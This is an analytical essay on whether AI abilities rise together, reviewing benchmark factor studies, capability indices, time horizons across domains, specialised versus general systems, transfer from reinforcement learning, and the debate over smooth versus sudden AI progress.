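Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance in those scores, compared with 40–60% typically found in batteries of human intelligence tests.

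Krakauer then split the models by release date, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school mathematics, contest mathematics and short programming problems. The first component explained 92% of the variance for the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next seven, and 64% for the four released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer interprets this to mean that companies had stopped using the same approach and begun to specialise.

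The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the eight earlier models at random, which destroys any real relationship, the first component still explained more than 61% in one trial out of twenty. Chance produces even higher percentages with four models, so 64% is compatible with a strong general factor or with none. The earlier fall is a little more convincing, but it might have happened because leading models were approaching full marks on some of the tests, which leaves only small differences that are mostly noise.

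Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. He interprets this as a sign that abilities trade off against each other, but removing the general factor itself produces negative correlations, because a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this effect alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

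Studies with more models also find a strong first component. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026, in which 96 model configurations had scores on all of twelve benchmarks. (One model can appear several times with different reasoning settings.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses ten benchmarks from the same leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, analyses a more varied collection, including computer use, video and a factory-building game.

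| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

Burnham named the second component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but its meaning was obvious. Models with a high value were good at acting as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

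### Why the percentages differ

The result depends heavily on which models are included. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models with scores on the four benchmarks, the first component explained 93% of the variance, more than it did within any single period. Pooling very weak and very strong models makes the tests look similar, because the strong models score higher on all of them.

The share of variance explained by the first component also depends on the choice of tests. It must be at least 20% with five tests and about 8% with twelve. Similar tests raise it. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Burnham's varied collection would therefore tend to give a lower share. It also had many gaps, which he filled with estimates from similar models.

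The number of factors depends partly on the analyst's rule for when to stop counting. According to Zhu, earlier studies found one factor in 591 models, three in 29 models and eight in 60 models. Zhu's strict rule gave one. But three factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than the average of a model's other scores did, at least with the simple statistical methods that fitted best. For the four benchmarks closest to paid work, that average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%.

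That 77% is probably the most useful number here for a forecaster. It means tests of professional tasks and tests of academic knowledge mostly rank models in the same order. It may be slightly too high, because each prediction also used the other work-related benchmarks.

### How Epoch AI turns many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a general factor from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

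expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
- α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. Software finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores.

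This method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model has a score only on an easy benchmark and a new model has one only on a hard benchmark, a mid-level model with scores on both connects them. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

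Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but the formula still explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models beating their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and Gemini models doing so on one that uses images.

The ECI can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other fields. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but it scales each to rise at the same overall pace as the general index (*Domain-specific ECI*). The separate indices do help identify a company's relative strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which is less than a month of progress at the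 recent rate of about 14 points a year.

### Removing the effect of time

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone can create a general factor. Suppose models A and B in the invented table came out in 2024, and C and D in 2025. The 2024 models average 40 on every test, and the 2025 models average 80. Subtracting each year's average from its models' scores leaves the following:

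| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2024) | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| B (2024) | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| C (2025) | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| D (2025) | +10 | +10 | −10 |

Coding and law scores are now perfectly negatively correlated, and a model's maths score doesn't predict either. The general factor, which explained 82% of the variance before, has disappeared because it came entirely from the difference between the two years.

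In real data, adjusting for time makes the factor smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Krakauer fitted a trend over time to each of the five benchmarks and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

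Release date is partly a proxy for other things, including model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied openly available models and found that the dominant factor appeared to mostly reflect their size. According to Zhu's summary, adjusting for size cut the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

Among models of the same age or size, those that are better at one thing still tend to be better at others. But someone predicting AGI has the broader question of whether next year's models will improve at everything. The shared upward trend is evidence that they will, as long as whatever has caused it continues.

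### What a strong factor can hide

AI abilities can be jagged relative to human abilities and still share a strong general factor, because the factor is based only on how models compare with each other. Suppose every model were far above human level at recalling facts and far below it at reading diagrams. If better models were better at both, scores on the two tests could still correlate perfectly.

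Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models, mostly from 2025. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. People got about 81% right with pictures but only about 44% when the same kind of puzzle used text, whereas models generally did better with text. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09), so a general index would have been a poor predictor of this ability.

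Related abilities also don't always rise together. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many different ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Models that produced more ideas on these questions also tended to produce more on general questions (a correlation of 0.76), but the rankings differed. Stronger models also varied more from question to question, partly because a model that rarely produces more than a few ideas has little room to vary. The researchers used another model to judge whether the ideas were coherent and different, and did not test whether they would work.

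Companies also know which benchmarks people watch. If a company trains its models for ten popular tests, scores on all ten will rise together even if the training for one does nothing for the others. Benchmarks rarely include work that is hard to score, so such work can do little to weaken the correlation.

### Time horizons in different domains

Time horizons allow a more direct comparison because they measure AI ability in hours of human work in every domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated them from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. Its results describe models much older than today's, but it is still the main comparison of this kind.

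| Domain | Time horizon at 50% success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

All the domains were improving exponentially or faster, but from very different starting points. A domain fifty-fold behind another needs about 5.6 doublings to reach the other's present level, which takes just under two years if it doubles every four months, but more than nine years if it doubles every 20 months, as self-driving did. Two domains can therefore be almost perfectly correlated over time and still reach human level many years apart.

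METR's estimates are rough. Some benchmarks lacked measured human times, and for those with only an overall score, METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The computer-use gap may exaggerate the difference in reasoning ability. On one benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined, a problem better tools might fix quickly. In video tests, longer clips were barely harder than short ones, so a time horizon had little meaning there.

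METR has since improved its measurements of software tasks without repeating the comparison across domains. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and still found a long-run doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It still refers readers to the 2025 study for other domains. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

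Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown that computer use follows the same pattern, but if it does, its horizon could grow quickly at first and then more slowly.

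### Which domains lag in late 2026

Among purely cognitive abilities, learning from experience lags most clearly. In July 2026, Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which tests this ability with a complex board game, and found that AI struggled. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that part of the weakness may lie in the software around the model. But keeping notes during one game is still far short of learning a job over several months.

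AI probably also lags at work without a clear right answer, though the lack of a clear answer that causes the lag also makes its size hard to measure. Unlike most jobs, METR's software tasks are self-contained and come with everything a newcomer needs to know. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it ran automatic tests. Management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that hardly appear in METR's comparison.

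Vision was a weakness in the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested. When searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also received a text description. Newer models may have closed much of this gap.

These weaknesses matter more for predicting when AI will meet a strict definition of AGI than another ten points on the ECI, because models could gain those points from mathematics and coding alone. A forecaster who extrapolates the average assumes that the slowest skills will keep up with it.

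### What correlation can say about cause

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want models that do everything, so developers fund all of that work at once.

Psychologists have long had a similar argument. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that this pattern doesn't require general intelligence. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Language models could easily work the same way, with reading, arithmetic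 and keeping track of a plan each contributing to many tasks.

Claude's profile of abilities is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and for a while its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics, so the coding work evidently didn't carry over completely. Even in a contingent world, abilities could keep rising together for years, as long as companies can afford the data and compute for each one. An AGI forecast would then depend on continued investment and on whether developers can build training tasks for the neglected domains, whereas in a deep world those domains would improve even if nobody worked on them.

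The most direct evidence on whether AI abilities rise together comes from experiments that train a model in one domain and measure what happens in the others. Results on an unusual task that developers hadn't trained for would also help, though outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. More scores from the same kinds of models on the same kinds of tests can't settle the question.

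## Do specialised systems beat general models, and do their gains spread?

Developers can specialise a system through its architecture, data, training or tools. The method matters for AGI timelines because a general model with a specialised tool is fairly easy to adapt to another field, but a network designed around proteins isn't. General models have overtaken specialised systems in mathematics and programming, but not in predicting protein structures or driving.

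### Mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It combines a pretrained language model with the reinforcement learning method behind AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Its language model suggests extra points and lines for the diagram, and a separate program uses fixed rules to work out what follows.

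AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Both systems used language models, but their data, training and tools were specific to mathematics.

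A year later, an experimental OpenAI model won gold without Lean. It scored 35 points within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and only 26 of the 630 contestants beat it, according to Scientific American. Google DeepMind got the same score. OpenAI calls its system a general-purpose reasoning model. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how a team of three used general reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal proof tools. This approach matters more for AGI timelines than the seven extra points because few fields have a tool comparable to Lean.

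General models then began to solve research problems. In August 2026 an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Developers now often use Lean to check a proof after a model has found it, which can take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI.

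### How general was the Navier–Stokes system?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work:

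1. Staff gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity.
3. Staff moved agents from other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model when it became available.
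4. After the groups had worked separately for a while, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

None of these steps requires special software for fluids, so OpenAI could use much the same system on other problems. It is harder to tell how general the model was. In its account, OpenAI describes an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, with unprecedented results on benchmarks that included mathematics, but never calls it general-purpose. In The Deep View's *A future OpenAI model is already breaking new ground*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company was training the system for "general purpose intelligence". But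 OpenAI hasn't said how much of the training was mathematics, so specialised training may have contributed a lot.

People also contributed a lot. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the proof relied heavily on a technique developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built solutions with infinite speeds by combining an infinite sequence of ordinary solutions, and the remaining obstacle was that the outside force in their construction wasn't smooth. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were using the same approach, with AI's help, on closely related problems. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours of their progress but denies having seen their work.

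A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof also differs from the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is still a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. The same model needed far less computing for most of its later results. In October OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens. On that estimate, Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times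 as many tokens as the average result.

The October results covered most broad areas of mathematics, so the model can do serious research without thousands of agents. But OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of the roughly 4,000 the model attempted.

### Programming

The clearest comparison between a specialised system and a more general one comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). To compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI turned its general reasoning model o1 into a system called o1-ioi. It first gave o1 extra reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, then added a contest strategy designed by hand:

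1. Split each problem into the subtasks for which the contest awards points.
2. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run them on 256 inputs that the model has written, and group together programs that give the same outputs.
4. Rank the groups, partly by whether their programs pass the contest's public tests.
5. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, had no such strategy. The researchers generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate. They also tested the models on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that rates its users.

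| System | Contest-specific additions | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | None | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | Training | 1807 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | Training and a simple filter | 2092 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | Training and tools | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | None | 2724 | 396 |

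The specialised additions raised o1's rating by 541 points, and more than half of that gain came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. The move to o3 added another 510 points. Specialisation therefore raised the rating about as much as one new generation of model did, and its advantage lasted only a few months.

The comparison doesn't show that contest strategies are useless, because OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning and didn't report how it would have done with o1-ioi's strategy. But o3 had learned part of that strategy on its own. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' answers.

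A hand-built strategy can still help a weaker model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, reached gold at IOI 2025 with software that generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked them. This suggests that specialisation can produce a result sooner without changing which kind of system eventually does best.

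### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind revealed in 2020, predicts that shape. It starts by finding similar proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often has to compensate for a change at the other.

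The network keeps a table of information about every pair of positions and updates it using attention. Some updates compare three positions at a time. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The final part of the network turns the table into three-dimensional coordinates, and the system runs several times to refine the result.

Google DeepMind specialised AlphaFold 2's architecture, data and training for predicting protein structures. It was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about fifty years. For many proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

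General-purpose language models have not replaced AlphaFold. The best-known attempt to predict protein structures with a language-model approach is ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022. It learned from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and it didn't need to look up related proteins. It was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on average, and it still worked only on proteins. A general assistant can run AlphaFold as a tool, so there is little commercial reason to train a huge model to do a job that a small one already does cheaply.

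AlphaFold changed biology much more than it changed AI. Researchers have reused its methods to design new proteins and to predict how proteins bind to other molecules, but developers of language models have had little use for its network, which enforces the geometry of triangles. Ideas have mostly moved from other areas of AI into AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 uses the attention mechanism from language models, and AlphaFold 3 uses a technique from image generators.

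### Driving and robots

Waymo's self-driving cars use a specialised system that combines cameras, radar and laser sensors with detailed maps and software trained on driving data. They carry passengers without a human driver in several American cities. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Google started work on self-driving cars in 2009, but its project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the general public only in 2020. Waymo still expands city by city, and its cars can have trouble in unusual situations. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and blocked the road.

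Waymo has also experimented with general models, including EMMA, a driving model described in 2024 and built on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and writes out the car's planned path as text. It did well on standard planning tests, but it could handle only a few images at a time, didn't use the laser sensors and needed a lot of computation. General knowledge helped, but it wasn't enough for a car that has to react quickly and almost never make a serious mistake.

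Robot developers have gone further in combining the two approaches. They often start with a general model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots so that it can also produce movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the same training on web data. In 2025 a model from the company Physical Intelligence could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often made mistakes.

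The Deep View reported from the IFA technology fair in Berlin that by September 2026 shoppers could buy humanoid robots that box, dance and climb stairs. Leif Lindner, who runs the fair, said robot developers in Shenzhen still regarded the need for vast amounts of data as one of their biggest problems. A general model can recognise a mug it has never seen before, but the robot still needs practice picking things up.

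### What happens when a model trains in only one domain

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains from specialised training spread. They further trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers. The reinforcement-trained copy also improved at coding and science questions. The imitation-trained copy improved at science but became worse at several other tasks, and its instruction-following score fell from 69% to 42%.

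Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same Qwen model and mathematics problems from the same collection, and also trained a Gemma model from Google. The table shows the percentage-point change in scores after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
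| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | Not reported | −8.2 | +9.3 |

The 55-point gain in planning is probably misleading. Before the extra training, the same Qwen model scored 11% on this test in the first study and 54% in the second. The two teams must have run or marked the test differently, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format. The smaller gains in coding and science are more convincing because both teams found them and started from similar scores. But Gemma hardly showed these gains, and it also improved much less at mathematics.

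Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. With a single training problem, their theory gives:

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × g^c

- g is how many times more likely training made that strategy on the training problem.
- c is how similar the model's representation of the new task is to that of the training problem. It is 0 if they are unrelated.

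Training that improves a model in one domain can harm it in another. Suppose a model writes equations half the time and uses trial and error the other half, on both a mathematics problem and a new puzzle. Training makes it write equations 90% of the time on the mathematics problem. If c is 0.5, it will write equations 75% of the time on the puzzle. This helps if equations solve the puzzle, but if only trial and error works, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy falls from 50% to 25%.

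Some of the team's measurements fit this theory. Across 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2. On the AIME 2024 contest, its success rate with one attempt rose from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. On one planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, that share rose from 34% to 51%. Training often makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, but sometimes it also lets the model solve new problems.

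The most negative evidence comes from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement training. On average, scores rose 2.9 points in the domains the developers had trained on and fell 3.2 points elsewhere. Results outside those domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

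Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in code and one in knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It improved at code but got worse at the knowledge-based subjects. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, which may have left less for further training to improve.

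Other experiments found larger benefits between formal subjects:

- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles, using both imitation and reinforcement learning. The share of hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.
- *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, even though the model remained poor at the games.
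- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found improvements in nine of the twelve cases where it trained a model in one domain and tested it in another. Training on mathematics helped all three of the other domains, but training in those domains had little effect on mathematics or made it worse. It measured guaranteed levels of performance rather than ordinary test scores.

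Studies don't always agree on whether gains in one domain spread to others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. The evidence on agents, which matter more for AGI than logic tests, is also mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a model to use code on mathematics problems, and this skill carried over to subjects such as biology and business. But *M2A* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier work that better mathematical reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's performance as an agent.

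Pretraining may explain part of the pattern. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other domains helped most with mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, and helped little with logic, simulation and work with tables. Training on all the domains together worked at least as well as training on one, which gives some support to Amodei's argument for variety.

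These experiments used far smaller models than Claude or GPT and much less training, so their exact numbers are weak evidence about the leading models. Still, the results make it unlikely that success in mathematics will automatically make a model good at legal work or office management. In the earlier example of 20 fields, the realistic case is between progress in each field being fully independent and one advance being enough for all of them. Progress in formal subjects is more closely linked than progress in the other fields.

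### Three ways an advance could affect AGI's date

An advance in one field can bring AGI closer if developers reuse its method elsewhere or if its output speeds up AI development. Otherwise it only shows what is possible, which may persuade people to change their forecasts or invest more but doesn't directly improve other AI systems.

| Advance | Have developers reused the method elsewhere? | Does the output speed up AI development? |
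|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Partly, since reinforcement learning with automatic checks is now standard, but OpenAI developed o1 at about the same time | No |
| Olympiad models of 2025 | Probably, since the training methods were general | Not directly |
| Navier–Stokes | The agent system could work on other problems | No sign of it so far |
| o1-ioi | Little, although similar strategies help weaker models in contests | No |
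| o3 | Yes, in later reasoning models | Yes, because such models can write software for AI research |
| AlphaFold | Mostly within biology | No |
| Waymo | Little outside driving | No |
| General robot models | Mostly in other robots | Not yet |

The Navier–Stokes proof won't help anyone train a better model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* calls the problem "important but useless", and the mathematician James Maynard told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that people had struggled to extract any understanding from the proof. But the model that found the proof could still affect when AGI arrives if its skill carries over to AI research, as Patel expects.

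Another OpenAI result from October 2026 disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly. In theory this could lead to more efficient algorithms in many fields, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. But an algorithm that is faster in theory can be useless for problems of practical size, and training a language model doesn't usually require solving problems of this kind.

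AlphaFold mostly shows what a specialised network can do with a well-defined target and decades of careful measurements. Few other fields have both, so AlphaFold's success was never strong evidence that AGI was near. Waymo's record is a better warning of how long it can take to handle the last few unusual cases. A robot that could do any household chore would barely affect the date of AGI as defined here, because the definition covers only cognitive tasks. The robot would matter more if it could also build data centres or run laboratory experiments.

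## Has AI progress been smooth or has it come in jumps?

Anyone who predicts AGI by extending a trend line assumes that progress will stay close to that line. Whether past progress has been smooth depends on how it is measured. Training loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, but scores on a single test often stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply. New methods appear irregularly, and a few matter far more than the rest. Usefulness can change suddenly when a system becomes reliable enough for people to depend on it.

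### Christiano's case for continuity and Yudkowsky's reply

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano took over from Robin Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build that version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the world, so extremely intelligent AI should arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

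Christiano also gave a way to test this. World output should double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, published as a transcript, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system has precursors but denied that they must have comparable effects. He argued that an AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95% of the ability, or even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but produced very little power. In his view, AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go.

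Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the gap between chimpanzees and people, which Yudkowsky had already cited in the debate with Hanson. Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could jump as a side effect of something else. AI companies, he said, work on usefulness directly and should pick up the intermediate gains. Yudkowsky replied that this shows why AI might be different, but not that it will be.

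World output may be a poor way to settle the argument. Yudkowsky expected it to stay near its trend until the very end, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from raising it much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly speeds up its release if trials and approval take up nearly all the time. The long series of increasingly useful language models since 2021 fits Christiano's account better, but the absence of an economic boom so far is compatible with both accounts.

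In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump, and asked whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs.

### Jumps in other technologies

Chess is one of 38 trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated substantially in 2020. The group measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, which makes it a 95-year discontinuity.

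| Result | Number of trends |
|---|---|
| Examined | 38 |
| At least one jump of 10 years or more | 20 |
| At least one jump of 100 years or more | 15 |
| At least one jump of 100 years or more that clearly broke the earlier trend | 12 |

About a third of the trends had a large, clear jump. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain one.

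Ten events caused all the large, clear jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests explanations for several of them.

| Event | What jumped | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Planes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly far enough |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to be very fast to get that far |
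| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | New physics, a critical mass and enormous spending |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | A new class of materials |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted small shells and poor accuracy |

The others were an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge.

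Whether progress showed a jump depended heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper source of explosive power. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This is a reason to expect a broad index of AI ability to be smoother than any one test.

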